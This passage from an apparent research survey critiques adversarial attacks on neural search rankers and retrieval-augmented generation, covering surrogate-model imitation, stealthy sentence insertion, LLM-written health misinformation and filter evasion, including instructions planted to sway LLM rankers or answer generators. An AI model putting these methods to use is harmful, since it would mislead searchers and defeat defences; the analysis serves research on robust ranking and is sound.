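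A document written from scratch has no earlier rank to improve on, so the attacker needs to define success by a threshold, such as reaching the top ten. Ben-Tov and Sharif build each passage by joining a fixed piece of information to an optimised trigger, so the payload and the vector are separate parts. A language model could instead write an article in which the same sentences make the false claim and match the query. The claim would still be the payload, but nobody could remove the vector without removing the claim too.

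An attacker who uses a *meaningless passage* has no content to deliver and does harm only by pushing good results out of users' view. That damage would count as the payload in the malware sense of the word, but in the ranking sense the attack has no payload. Ben-Tov and Sharif's mathematics covers attacks with and without content to deliver, since they first derive an objective that doesn't restrict the passage's content and then require the passage to carry chosen information.

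An instruction in a document can be a vector or a payload, depending on which model it addresses. If it tells a language-model ranker to put the document first, it is a vector, and the rest of the document is the payload. In retrieval-augmented generation, an attacker may instead address an instruction to the model that writes the answer. That instruction is a payload even though its intended reader is a machine, because the attacker needs the retriever to deliver it. Ben-Tov and Sharif list the delivery of such an instruction as one aim of their kind of attack.

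The terms "payload" and "vector" fit *demotion* worst. When Wang and colleagues add words to a document to lower its score, the words work as a vector and can be deleted again. The document is not a payload, because the attacker wants fewer people to see it. The attacker has no reason to preserve its message and could garble the text if nobody would notice. An attacker can also demote a document by promoting others, which may have payloads of their own. A company that buries a critical news story under ten flattering articles wants readers to see those articles. If it uses ten pages of gibberish instead, there is no payload. "Target document" is the safer term when a threat model covers both promotion and demotion.

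### Indirect relevance

Bigdeli and colleagues place a further condition on the vector, which they call *indirect relevance*. The inserted sentence $s$ must neither answer the query $q$ nor contain it. They write this as:

$$s\not\models q$$

In logic, the symbol means that one statement does not entail another. A query is usually a question or a few keywords, which no statement can entail, so the formula is shorthand for the verbal rule.

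The mildest version of that rule forbids the sentence only to *directly* answer the query or *explicitly* contain it. *Datasets for Supervised Adversarial Attacks on Neural Rankers*, by Khosrojerdi, Bigdeli and colleagues, describes the same method of generating data but also excludes implicit answers and paraphrases of the query. The prompt that Bigdeli and colleagues give their language model is stricter still and rules out any hint of an answer or reference to the query.

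The two papers also give different reasons for the condition. Bigdeli and colleagues impose it for stealth, since readers and filters easily spot a page that repeats the query. Khosrojerdi and colleagues say it is necessary to distinguish manipulation from legitimate additions to a page. Stealth is a reason to ban repetition of the query, but that ban does not help distinguish manipulation from improvement, because a sentence that only repeats the query gives the searcher no new information. Only the ban on answers could help make that distinction.

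Many attacks don't meet the condition of indirect relevance and aren't presented as meeting it. EMPRA moves a document's sentences towards an "anchor text", which can be the query itself. *Illusions of Relevance* includes experiments that insert the query or its key terms. Attacks on retrieval-augmented generation often append the whole query to the poisoned document. Defining an attack by indirect relevance would exclude all these insertions of the query, as well as the keyword stuffing of the 1990s, so it makes more sense as an optional constraint on the attacker.

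It is also unclear how well CRAFT meets the condition. Bigdeli and colleagues describe explicit checks on a candidate's rank and vocabulary, but only a prompt instruction for indirect relevance. At test time, the procedure inserts several candidate sentences and keeps the one that produces the best rank. The vocabulary check works against indirect relevance, because it requires at least five terms associated with the query, or close equivalents, drawn from the query and the top-ranked documents. If the query has only six or seven words, a sentence that passes this check can easily be close to a paraphrase of it.

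In one published example, the query is "learn how to fill out income tax return" and the target, at position 72, is a passage about employee expenses and the tax status of people who work for a congregation. CRAFT adds an opening sentence saying roughly that filling out a tax return involves checking each section for accuracy, and the passage rises to position 4. The added sentence repeats most of the query's words and gives little advice. It arguably passes the mildest version of the rule, but it fails the version that excludes paraphrase.

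Other examples clearly break the rule. For a query asking what oxycodone is, the inserted sentence explains that it is a prescription opioid, often combined with acetaminophen. For a query asking which county Toledo, Ohio, is in, the sentence mentions Lucas County, the correct answer. Bigdeli and colleagues present both as attacks that missed their target rank, so these two did not inflate the top-ten rates. But they show that the trained model sometimes writes answers, and it probably also does so when the attack succeeds. The paper does not report how often that happens.

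### When the higher rank is deserved

If the added text makes the document useful for the query, ranking it higher may be correct. Someone who searches for oxycodone and finds a correct one-sentence explanation has received what they asked for, even if a rambling story about withdrawal follows it. Counting this promotion as a successful attack treats correct ranking as an error.

Khosrojerdi and colleagues' definition contains a reply. It forbids the inserted sentence from answering the query, explicitly or implicitly, so an edit that helps the searcher by answering it does not count as adversarial, and any remaining promotion looks like the ranker's mistake. The reply is neat, but the rule excludes some edits that are adversarial and includes some that are not.

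The rule excludes attacks that should count. Suppose the query asks whether a certain herb cures diabetes and the attacker inserts a sentence saying that it does. The rule does not count this as an attack because the sentence directly answers the query, but the answer is false and a standard example of health misinformation. To include such attacks, the rule would have to exclude only *correct* answers, which would require someone to check the facts.

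The indirect relevance rule also admits honest improvements. For example, a web page might have a table of safe doses but never name the medicine. The owner then adds a line saying that the table applies to ibuprofen for adults. That line satisfies the rule because it does not itself answer the query "how much ibuprofen can an adult take", but it makes the table a good answer. The rule applies only to the new sentence, whereas the ranker scores the whole document and the searcher reads it.

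A better test compares the documents before and after the edit. Let $u(q,d)$ be the usefulness of a document for a query, as careful human assessors would grade it. The ranker has made a mistake if the score goes up and the usefulness does not:

$$f(q,d^{adv})>f(q,d)\quad\text{while}\quad u(q,d^{adv})\le u(q,d)$$

This gives the right result for the herb and the dose table, but it misses edits that improve a page slightly and raise its rank far too much. The advice to check each section of a tax return may have made that passage a little more useful. However, the passage overtook 68 others, which was justified only if it was now better than each of them. That seems very unlikely for a text about employee expenses.

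The objection is therefore stronger for Easy-5 documents, which one good sentence could turn into decent results, than for Hard-5 documents. Bigdeli and colleagues sorted 100 failed attacks from each group by cause, with a language model's help. Topic mismatch explained 67 of the Hard-5 failures and 24 of the Easy-5 ones. In one failed attack, the document was about waiting times for disability hearings and the query was about the length of a day on Venus. Adding a sentence about Venus could not make that document a good result unless the sentence itself answered the query.

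Another reply accepts that the higher rank may be correct and locates the harm in the payload. A page can answer the query accurately in its first line and sell a fake cure in the rest. The page is relevant, but the user still gets the sales pitch. *Illusions of Relevance* describes an attack of this kind, which adds a sentence to a high-ranking passage that may fully deserve its place. Indirect relevance does not matter here, because the attacker profits from giving the searcher something useful. Better scoring of topical relevance alone would not stop this attack. The system would also have to assess whether a page is trustworthy, or score its parts separately.

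Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the ordinary business of editing pages so that they rank well, but researchers use the term inconsistently. Ben-Tov and Sharif use "SEO" for the attack itself, while Bigdeli and colleagues, in the EMPRA paper, speak of "black-hat SEO", which implies that there is a legitimate kind. The same edit can be legitimate or manipulative, depending on whether it makes the page serve searchers better. Suppose a plumber adds the sentence "We serve Leeds and Bradford" to a website in order to rank for searches from those cities. This is good optimisation if the sentence is true, because it helps people there find a plumber who will come, and manipulation if it is false. The wording and the wish to rank well are the same in both cases, so neither can mark the boundary, and a ranker that uses only the text cannot distinguish them.

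Some cases will stay unclear, because usefulness comes in degrees and assessors disagree. That is tolerable for a working definition, but experimenters need to specify whether they are measuring harm to users or mistakes by the ranker. The target documents in the MS MARCO experiments are ordinary passages with no malicious message, so promoting them can't demonstrate harm to users. It can only show that the ranker made a mistake, and whether it did depends heavily on whether the inserted sentence made the document more useful. Bigdeli and colleagues measure rank, similarity to the original, fluency and detectability, but not whether the edited document has become a better result. Assessors could grade a sample of documents before and after the edit, together with the documents that each one overtook. Only promotions past more useful documents would then count as the ranker's mistakes.

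## Payload fidelity, fluency and stealth

An attacker who edits a page to raise its rank usually also wants the text to keep its message (*fidelity*), read well (*fluency*), and hide the manipulation from anyone who might remove or distrust the page (*stealth*). Papers often group these goals under one term, such as "quality" or "imperceptibility", but a document can meet one of them and fail the others.

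A sales page with a string of disconnected words at the top still contains its whole pitch, so it has fidelity but not fluency. A polished rewrite that no longer recommends the product has lost fidelity, even though it is fluent. A well-written page that opens by repeating the searcher's query word for word is also fluent, but a simple text comparison will detect the repetition. Readers could not see the gibberish keywords that some 1990s pages contained in the same colour as the background, but a filter that reads the page's code finds them at once.

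The objectives in *Led to Mislead*, by Bigdeli and colleagues, show how easily fidelity, fluency and stealth are confused. The paper's fluency objective requires the inserted text to be hard for automated filters to detect, and its stealth objective also requires the document to reach the top $k$. Its "linguistic coherence" check is the vocabulary check from the previous section, which a jumbled list of query terms would pass.

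### Measures of fidelity

The EMPRA paper states fidelity as the similarity threshold given earlier, $\mathrm{CoreSim}(d,d^{adv})\ge\lambda$. Bigdeli and colleagues describe CoreSim as a comparison of the key content that the attacker wants users to see, but their threat model gives no formula for it and no value for $\lambda$. None of the evaluation metrics they list compares the content of $d$ and $d^{adv}$. The 2026 version of the paper adds loss of content to its list of weaknesses in earlier attacks, because a high rank is useless to an attacker whose message has changed.

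To apply the condition, an experimenter needs a number. *Led to Mislead* reports four, each averaged over the target documents.

*Semantic similarity* is the F1 version of BERTScore, a common measure for generated text. A language model turns every token into a vector that depends on its context, and each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text. With $x_i$ for the vectors of the original and $y_j$ for those of the altered document, all scaled to length one:

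$$R=\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_i\max_j x_i^{\top}y_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{|d^{adv}|}\sum_j\max_i x_i^{\top}y_j,\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall $R$ is high when everything in the original document has a close counterpart in the altered one. Precision $P$ falls when the altered document contains material not in the original.

*Tokens inserted* is the amount of text that the attacker added. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version into the other. *ROUGE-L recall* is the share of the original that survives in order:

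$$\text{ROUGE-L recall}=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(d,d^{adv})}{|d|}$$

Here $\mathrm{LCS}$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both versions in the same order, with gaps allowed. If an attacker only inserts text, this recall is always 1.

### A reversed message with perfect recall

Suppose the payload is this thirteen-word paragraph: "Willow tea cures back pain. Drink two cups a day for a week." The table compares four edits, counting whole words and ignoring punctuation. The complete rewrite is: "A sore back goes away after seven days of willow tea twice daily."

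| Edit | Words inserted | Edit distance | ROUGE-L recall | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "The claim below is false" at the start | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | Reversed |
| Replace "cures" with "heals" | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | Kept |
| Replace "cures" with "worsens" | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | Reversed |
| Rewrite completely | 0 | 13 | 0.15 | Kept |

The edit with perfect recall includes a warning not to believe the advertisement, while the edit with the worst recall keeps the sales pitch intact. The two single-word replacements have identical scores but opposite meanings. These measures count preserved words, so they are useful for checking whether an attacker followed an insertion-only rule, but not whether the message survived.

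BERTScore roughly compares meanings, but it barely changes when the warning sentence is added to a longer payload. Suppose the warning adds five tokens to the start of a 100-token paragraph. Even if the new tokens matched nothing and the other 100 matched perfectly, precision would be 100/105 and the F1 score 0.98. In practice the warning would also shift the vectors of the old tokens a little, but a document with a warning that negates its message would probably still pass any threshold that ordinary attacks can meet.

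The willow tea example shows that inserted text can change a document's core message even when the original text is unaltered. Bigdeli and colleagues argue that their attack preserves the core message because it leaves the original text unaltered. They also require that the inserted text not shift the document's meaning, which excludes the warning sentence, but they don't enforce this anywhere in their pipeline and assess fidelity only after the attack is finished. They suggest a future improvement, discarding training examples whose semantic similarity falls below a threshold, but this would let the warning sentence through.

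No attacker would write such a sentence on purpose, but a language model generating thousands of insertions might do so by accident, particularly when the payload is false. CRAFT's generator works from the five top-ranked documents for the query. If those documents are accurate and the payload is a bogus cure, a sentence modelled on them could easily contradict the page it is supposed to promote.

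There is slight evidence that contradictions occur. Bigdeli and colleagues sorted a sample of failed attacks by cause and labelled 8 of 100 Easy-5 cases and 1 of 100 Hard-5 cases "semantic defects". The label covers sentences that conflict with the payload and sentences that use a word in the wrong sense, such as an options-trading definition of "straddle" inserted into a passage about gymnastics. They did not sort the successful attacks this way, so nobody knows how many documents reached the top ten while contradicting themselves.

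A more direct measure would start from the claims that the attacker wants to convey. With $C$ for that list of claims:

$$\mathrm{Fidelity}(C,d^{adv})=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\big[d^{adv}\text{ still asserts }c\big]$$

Someone has to judge each claim, which is slower than counting words. But the measure gives the right answer for all four edits of the willow tea advertisement.

### What the published figures separate

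*Led to Mislead* reports average semantic similarity for eight attacks (two versions of CRAFT and six earlier methods) on six sets of target documents. Of these 48 averages, 29 round to 0.9, 17 to 0.8 and 2 to 0.7. On the easy MS MARCO targets, Brittle-BERT's disconnected trigger words score 0.9, the same as readable inserted sentences. Rounding to one decimal place can hide a difference of 0.09 or make a difference of 0.001 appear as 0.1.

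When the similarity scores do differ, the higher score sometimes goes to the attack that preserves less of the payload. On the hard MS MARCO targets, PRADA overwrites words of the payload and scores 0.9, while CRAFT leaves every word in place and scores 0.8. The BERTScore formula probably explains this. PRADA replaces words with synonyms, which have similar vectors, whereas CRAFT adds about 20 tokens that have no counterpart in an off-topic original and so lower the precision. For an insertion-only attack, BERTScore F1 therefore largely reflects how much text the attacker added and how far it strays from the original. The paper also does not report the similarity of two unrelated passages, so it is hard to say whether 0.8 is good.

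Subtracting the inserted tokens from the edit distance makes it more informative, because the result is roughly the number of original tokens the attack overwrote. The table gives this number for PRADA and AttChain, the two attacks that alter the payload's own words.

| Target documents | PRADA, tokens overwritten | AttChain, tokens overwritten | PRADA, similarity | AttChain, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
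| MS MARCO, Easy-5 | 13.0 | 16.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| MS MARCO, Hard-5 | 18.4 | 16.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| TREC 2019, Easy-5 | 14.4 | 13.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| TREC 2019, Hard-5 | 16.4 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| TREC 2020, Easy-5 | 14.9 | 13.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| TREC 2020, Hard-5 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

AttChain's total edit distance is about 32 to 39 tokens, roughly twice PRADA's, and Bigdeli and colleagues treat it as a sign of distortion. But more than half of that total is inserted text, and on five of the six sets AttChain overwrites fewer of the original tokens than PRADA, which substitutes synonyms. The edit distances therefore show that the rewriting attack damages about as much of the payload's wording as word substitution does. They don't measure which attack does more harm to the message, since swapping fifteen words for synonyms may leave a sales pitch intact, while a rewrite that drops one "not"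 can reverse it.

Two of the published figures look like misprints. For PAT on the hard MS MARCO targets, the paper reports 11.2 inserted tokens and an edit distance of 6.3, which is impossible because edit distance includes insertions. For IDEM, it reports 11.2 inserted tokens and an edit distance of 22.4, but the two should be equal because IDEM only inserts. On the TREC queries the two numbers agree for both attacks, apart from a difference of 0.1 in one case, so the errors don't affect the comparison above.

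### Fidelity judged by stance

Some payloads convey essentially one claim, for example about whether a treatment works. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) measures fidelity by checking whether a document takes the *stance* the attacker intended. In its attack, Few-Shot Adversarial Prompting (FSAP), a language model receives up to three harmful documents written by people and writes a new document for the target query. Edit distance and ROUGE-L recall do not apply because there is no original document to compare with the new one.

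The queries come from the Health Misinformation Tracks that TREC ran in 2020 and 2021. The 2020 topics were about treatments for COVID-19, such as whether vitamin D cures it, and the documents were news articles from the first four months of that year. The 2021 topics covered general medicine, and the documents were web pages. Human assessors had graded the documents for relevance, correctness and credibility. The researchers kept the topics that had at least one helpful and one harmful document, which left 22 of 46 topics from 2020 and 27 of 35 from 2021. Each topic's ranking pool contained up to ten helpful and ten harmful documents.

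FSAP has two versions, one that takes its examples from the target query and one that takes them from unrelated queries. Both were compared with simpler uses of a language model: rewriting or paraphrasing a known harmful document, inverting the facts in a helpful one, and writing from only the query and the desired stance (the Liar attack).

Two trained rerankers, MonoBERT and MonoT5, and two OpenAI embedding models then scored the documents. The main metric is the share of a topic's helpful documents that each new document outranks. When GPT-4o wrote the documents using examples from unrelated queries, FSAP averaged about 90%, peaking at 96.4% on the 2020 topics and 97.2% on the 2021 topics. The Liar attack reached 99.2% in one case. Inverting facts achieved between 59% and 72%. Rewriting and paraphrasing often stayed below 50%, and in many cases did worse than the original harmful documents.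 All these figures come from comparisons with at most ten helpful documents, and don't show that a new page would be found in a search of the whole collection.

To check fidelity and stealth, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether each document took the intended stance and whether it looked adversarial. The table gives the paper's exact figures for both. The DeepSeek model is a small open model with 14.8 billion parameters.

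| Writer and attack | Topics | Intended stance (%) | Not flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FSAP with unrelated examples | 2020 | 67.9 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o, FSAP with unrelated examples | 2021 | 85.2 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o, FSAP with examples from the same query | 2021 | 98.7 | 85.6 |
| DeepSeek, FSAP with unrelated examples | 2020 | 31.1 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek, FSAP with unrelated examples | 2021 | 75.1 | 96.5 |
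| DeepSeek, Liar | 2020 | 35.2 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek, Liar | 2021 | 74.7 | 92.6 |

The DeepSeek result for 2020 is the clearest case of an attack that ranks well but usually fails to deliver the intended message. Its documents outranked more than 94% of the helpful ones on every ranker, but fewer than a third carried the intended stance. A well-written page explaining that vitamin D does not cure COVID-19 does no harm even when ranked first. The paper describes the open model's attack performance as nearly equal to GPT-4o's, but this is true only of the rankings.

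Whether a document takes the requested stance evidently depends more here on the model that writes it than on the attack method. FSAP leaves the model to infer the stance from examples, but even with the Liar attack, which states the stance outright, DeepSeek produced it in only 35.2% of cases. GPT-4o's Liar documents nearly always took the requested stance. These rates are therefore a poor guide to what a newer model would do.

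The detection figures are also hard to interpret without the stance figures. A detector has little to flag in a document that contains no misinformation, so an attack can look stealthy because it failed. Of DeepSeek's 2020 documents, 31.1% had the intended stance and 2.1% were flagged. If all the flagged documents had the intended stance, 93% of the documents with that stance escaped detection. If none did, all of them escaped. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 75% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so the paper's conclusion that DeepSeek's documents are harder to detect may be wrong for those with the intended stance. Reporting a separate detection rate for these documents would show whether it is.

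GPT-4o also wrote most of the documents it judged. It may rate its own style as unremarkable or recognise it, and the paper reports no comparison with human judgments to test either possibility.

### What fluency scores measure

The usual measure of fluency is *perplexity*, which is low when a language model finds each word $w_i$ easy to predict from the words before it. For a text of $N$ words:

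$$\mathrm{Perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Both *Led to Mislead* and the EMPRA paper compute it with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Bigdeli and colleagues also use the number of corrections a grammar checker proposes and the score of an *acceptability classifier*, a model trained to separate well-formed sentences from malformed ones. The table shows their results for MS MARCO. The grammar figures are based on a sample of 100 documents.

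| Version | Perplexity | Grammar corrections | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 45.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | 118.4 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Brittle-BERT | 135.3 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| PAT | 54.7 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| IDEM | 43.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| EMPRA | 40.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| AttChain | 46.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT | 42.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

These scores separate the attacks much better than semantic similarity does. PRADA and Brittle-BERT more than double the perplexity of the originals, while the attacks that insert whole sentences hardly change it or lower it. EMPRA has the lowest perplexity of all but nearly twice as many grammar corrections as the originals. A repetitive document can have low perplexity and still be clumsy, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

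A fluent sentence can also be senseless. In the tax example from the previous section, IDEM adds a circular statement that income tax returns are required to receive an income tax return, and the document's acceptability score rises from 0.87 to 0.89.

Averaging perplexity over the whole document hides short insertions. Suppose an 80-word passage has a perplexity of 40 and the attacker adds 20 words that, taken alone, have a perplexity of 200. The combined perplexity is $40^{0.8}\times 200^{0.2}$, or about 55, only 38% higher than the original. The added text would stand out clearly if each sentence were scored separately.

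### Stealth from whom?

Fluency is a property of the text, but stealth also depends on the observer, because observers have different information and look for different signs. A claim that a document is "undetectable" is incomplete without the observer's identity and false-alarm rate.

The simplest observer is a *perplexity filter*, which rejects documents above a threshold. It has no earlier version to compare with, as the experimenter does, and clean documents vary widely in perplexity. In CRAFT's training data, the untouched Hard-5 documents had an average perplexity of 55.8, while the manipulated Easy-5 documents averaged 41.9. A threshold between the two would reject many clean pages and admit many altered ones. A perplexity filter also misses some crude tricks. In the EMPRA experiments of Bigdeli and colleagues, copying the entire query to the start of each Easy-5 document gave a perplexity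 of 45.4, lower than the 49.0 for documents that GPT-4 had altered. The copied query put 86.9% of the documents into the top ten, although a filter that looked for the query's exact words would have caught every document altered this way.

*Led to Mislead* uses an acceptability classifier to detect adversarial text. Only 4% of Brittle-BERT's documents passed, and CRAFT's passed most often. This adds little to the fluency results, because the acceptability scores in the table above come from the same type of classifier, trained on the same dataset. The classifier judges whether sentences are well formed and was not trained to detect manipulation, so it would accept a grammatical advertisement in the middle of a medical article.

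The results from a term-based *spam filter* differed somewhat from those of the perplexity filter. On a sample of 100 documents, it flagged EMPRA and AttChain much more often than CRAFT, whose counts were close to those of the originals. IDEM was in between. The same EMPRA documents therefore did best against the perplexity filter but poorly against the spam filter. Bigdeli and colleagues limited the range of thresholds because other settings would have flagged too many unaltered documents.

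*Human readers* can notice that a sentence does not belong, even if its grammar is perfect. *Led to Mislead* did not test its attack on human readers. For EMPRA, Bigdeli and colleagues showed annotators original and altered documents, asked whether each looked normal, and had them rate its fluency. They conclude that people can fail to notice EMPRA's changes. With only 32 target documents, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ±17 percentage points. Annotators who know that some documents may be manipulated are also more suspicious than ordinary searchers, and less likely than subject experts to spot a subtle oddity.

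In retrieval-augmented generation, users see the chatbot's answer and perhaps a link, so they may never see an awkward passage that would put off a reader of the page. The attacker then has to get the passage past the filters at indexing time and the language model that reads the retrieved text. Bigdeli and colleagues expect fluent insertions to replace the common technique of appending the whole query, which a filter can spot easily.

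### When the defender adapts

All the detectors above were fixed before the test, and none had been trained on the attacks it faced. *Led to Mislead* comes with its code and trained models, so a search company could generate thousands of altered documents and train a classifier on them. The published pass rates show that existing general-purpose filters are inadequate against these attacks, but they are almost no evidence of how well a filter trained to detect them would work.

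Bigdeli and colleagues propose such a classifier and two other defences, but test none of them. A search system could compare a document's rank across paraphrases of the query, or across separately trained rankers, and flag documents whose position depends too much on a small addition. It could also train the ranker on altered documents with corrected labels and penalise large jumps in rank after small edits.

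Comparing rankers would work only if they have different weaknesses. CRAFT brought 44.5% of the Easy-5 documents into the top ten of the cross-encoder it was trained against and 43.1% into the top ten of another cross-encoder, so those two would often make the same mistake. Only 19.0% reached the top ten of a language-model reranker, which would make it a more useful comparison, although a slower one.

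The experiment on topic attacks by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest to testing a defender that adapts. Repeated retraining cut the attack's top-ten rate to below 1%. The defender watched for jumps in rank and did not need to recognise anything odd in the text, so even a perfectly fluent document could be detected if it suddenly rose 68 places.

A defender who adapts by adding a new classifier can end up flagging far more clean pages than manipulated ones. Suppose one page in 1,000 is manipulated, and the classifier catches 90% of those pages but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. In a million pages, it catches 900 manipulated pages and flags 9,990 clean ones, so about 92% of its alarms are false. The defender would have to review the flagged pages by hand, lower their rank only slightly, or accept a stricter threshold that misses more attacks. None of these papers reports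 enough about false alarms to make this calculation for a real system.

CRAFT was trained to raise ranks and had no feedback from the acceptability classifier or the spam filter, so an attacker who knew the filter might also adapt to it and evade it more often than the published figures suggest. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* leaves the interaction between detection and evasion to future work. Until that is studied, a threat model that includes stealth should state whether the attacker may test drafts against the filter and whether the defender may retrain after seeing the attack.

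## What the attacker knows about the ranker

An attacker has an advantage if they can test drafts against a spam filter or the ranker, or look inside the ranker. Papers usually describe the attacker's knowledge of the ranker with one of three terms. EMPRA, by Bigdeli and colleagues, defines a *white-box* attacker as one with full access to the model's architecture, settings and training data. A *gray-box* attacker has some of this information, and a *black-box* attacker has none and can usually only submit queries.

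An attacker can have one piece of knowledge without another, although these terms suggest a single scale. A former employee may know which public model runs a company's internal search but be unable to query it. A stranger can query a commercial search engine repeatedly without learning which model it uses. It is therefore clearer to ask separately whether the attacker knows the model's architecture, its parameters (the numbers learned in training), its gradients (how the score would respond to small changes in the input), its training data, the scores it gives, and the order in which it ranks documents.

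The table defines the usual settings by the answers to these questions. In *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues call score access "score-based" and rank-only access "decision-based".

| Setting | Architecture | Parameters | Gradients | Training data | Scores | Rank order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Gray-box | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |
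| Score access | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-only | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| No-query | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Knowing some things about a ranker lets an attacker work out others. An attacker who has the model's architecture and parameters can run it and compute scores and gradients. To work out a document's rank, the attacker also needs the text of the competing documents. The attacker may still lack the training data, because developers often publish a model's parameters without it.

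The rows cover only common combinations, and the former employee fits none of them. "Gray-box" is the least informative label, so a paper that uses it needs to list what its attacker knows. The EMPRA paper's example, an attacker who can see user reviews and ratings on Amazon, comes from research on recommender systems and has no obvious counterpart in search.

In the experiments, the researchers impose the black-box limit on themselves, since anyone can download MiniLM, the main model they attack. If a search company used the same model and attackers learned its name, they would have white-box access to an exact copy.

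### What each piece of knowledge lets the attacker compute

With *gradients*, an attacker can estimate the effect of many edits at once. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a loss that is low when the target document ranks well, and let $e_l$ be the vector that represents the token at position $l$. Replacing that token with one whose vector is $e'$ changes the loss by roughly:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx(e'-e_l)^{\top}\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}$$

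One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every position. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so a six-token trigger allows about 180,000 single replacements, and the attacker can estimate the effect of all of them from that one pass. An attacker with only score access would have to submit a query for each. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a word swap is not small, so attackers check the most promising replacements on the model itself.

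An attacker who sees *scores* can measure progress that isn't visible in the order. In the five-document example from the first section, document E started at 2.2 and D at 5.0. An edit that raises E to 4.9 leaves the order unchanged, so a rank-only attacker sees no effect, while an attacker with score access sees that the draft is much better and can build on it. A rank-only attacker also can't distinguish an edit that raises E to 5.1 from one that raises it to 7.3, because both put E directly above D and below B and C.

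*Rank order* is often visible only for the top of the list. Wu and colleagues show their attacker the positions in a partial list and assume that the attacker chooses targets from that list. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues also assume rank-only access, but their attacker gets feedback on documents as low as position 1,000. Many search engines would never show results that low, so "rank-only access" can mean quite different amounts of information.

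Knowing the ranker's *architecture* and *training data* helps the attacker build a similar model and use it to compute approximate scores and gradients, though the attacker can't work out which edit to make from those two facts alone.

### What white-box tests are for

Few real attackers can compute the gradients of a commercial ranker. Bigdeli and colleagues regard white-box attacks mainly as a research tool for building more resilient models. The purpose is to find the worst case. If $V$ is the set of insertions that the constraints allow, the worst case for one document is the highest score that any of them can produce:

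$$\max_{v\in V} f(q,d\oplus v)$$

This formula does not include the attacker's knowledge. Gradients make good edits easier to find but do not add edits to the set, so a defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one who knows less.

A white-box test finds only the best edit that its search reaches. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) ran HotFlip, a well-known gradient method, on a model whose gradients they could compute. Its six-word triggers moved 0.2% of the worst-ranked passages into the top fifty, while copying the query to the front of the passage, which requires no knowledge of the model, moved 89.0%. A failed white-box attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the tester has also tried several stronger methods and a few crude ones.

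### Imitating the victim

An attacker without access to the gradients can train an imitation of the ranker and use its gradients instead. The imitation is the most common kind of surrogate model. Both PRADA and PAT, the trigger attack from *Order-Disorder*, follow these steps:

1. Send the victim many queries and record the order of its results.
2. Treat this order as correct, as if human assessors had produced it.
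3. Train a new ranker to reproduce it.
4. Use the new ranker's gradients to design an edit that raises its score for the target document.
5. Apply the edited document to the victim and see whether it rises there too.

The last step relies on *transfer*, the tendency of an edit that manipulates one model's ranking to manipulate another's. Transfer is likely when the edit exploits something that raises a document's score in both models, but fails when it exploits a quirk of the imitation model.

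The two methods get different amounts of information from each ranked list. Wu and colleagues treat the top $k$ documents as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. If the victim returns A, B, C, D and E in that order and $k$ is 2, the imitation model learns from six comparisons, in which A and B each beat C, D and E, but it doesn't learn whether A beats B. Liu and colleagues compare documents in pairs, so the same list would give them up to ten comparisons.

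PRADA trains its imitation $f_s$ with a hinge loss, which for a relevant document $d^+$ and an irrelevant one $d^-$ is:

$$\max\big(0,\;\beta-f_s(q,d^+)+f_s(q,d^-)\big)$$

The margin $\beta$ is usually 1. If the imitation gives the two documents scores of 3.0 and 2.5, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the scores further apart. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero. The method needs only the order of the victim's results, not their scores.

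PRADA assumes that the attacker does not know the victim's architecture, but in the main experiment both the victim and the attacker's imitation of it are BERT models, so the attack starts from a correct guess. Wu and colleagues also attacked two older neural rankers with a different design and report that the method still works well. The attack uses the imitation only to find candidate word replacements, then tests each one on the victim and keeps it only if the document rises in the ranking.

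*Order-Disorder* built its training set from the 6,980 MS MARCO development queries. For each query, it paired the victim's top 25 results and four other documents with one another, which gave 406 pairs per query and about 2.7 million training examples in total. Using about 1,000 pairs per query produced slightly worse imitations, perhaps because many of the extra pairs were too easy to teach the model anything.

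The resulting imitation shared 77.0% of its top-ten results with MiniLM, the victim ranker. Two rankers that the researchers trained identically, apart from the random seed, shared 75.3%. By this measure, the imitation was about as close to MiniLM as two training runs of the same ranker are to each other.

### When "black-box" includes some training data

Liu and colleagues call their setting black-box and state that the attacker does not know the victim's training data, but they then allow the attacker to obtain a small part of it. An attacker with that data is gray-box under the EMPRA paper's definitions.

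Whether the leak affects the results depends on which of the researchers' three versions of the imitation the attack uses. The first trained on 2.56 million examples from MS MARCO before imitating the victim. The researchers compare this with 12.8 to 160 million examples for other rankers, so the "small part" is 1.6% to 20% of a normal training set. The second version trained first on Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. The third went straight to imitation. The table shows how many of the victim's top-ten results each version shared.

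| Training before imitation | Shared with MiniLM (%) | Shared with BERT-Large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of MS MARCO | 77.2 | 72.1 |
| Natural Questions | 77.0 | 71.3 |
| None | 70.9 | 66.1 |

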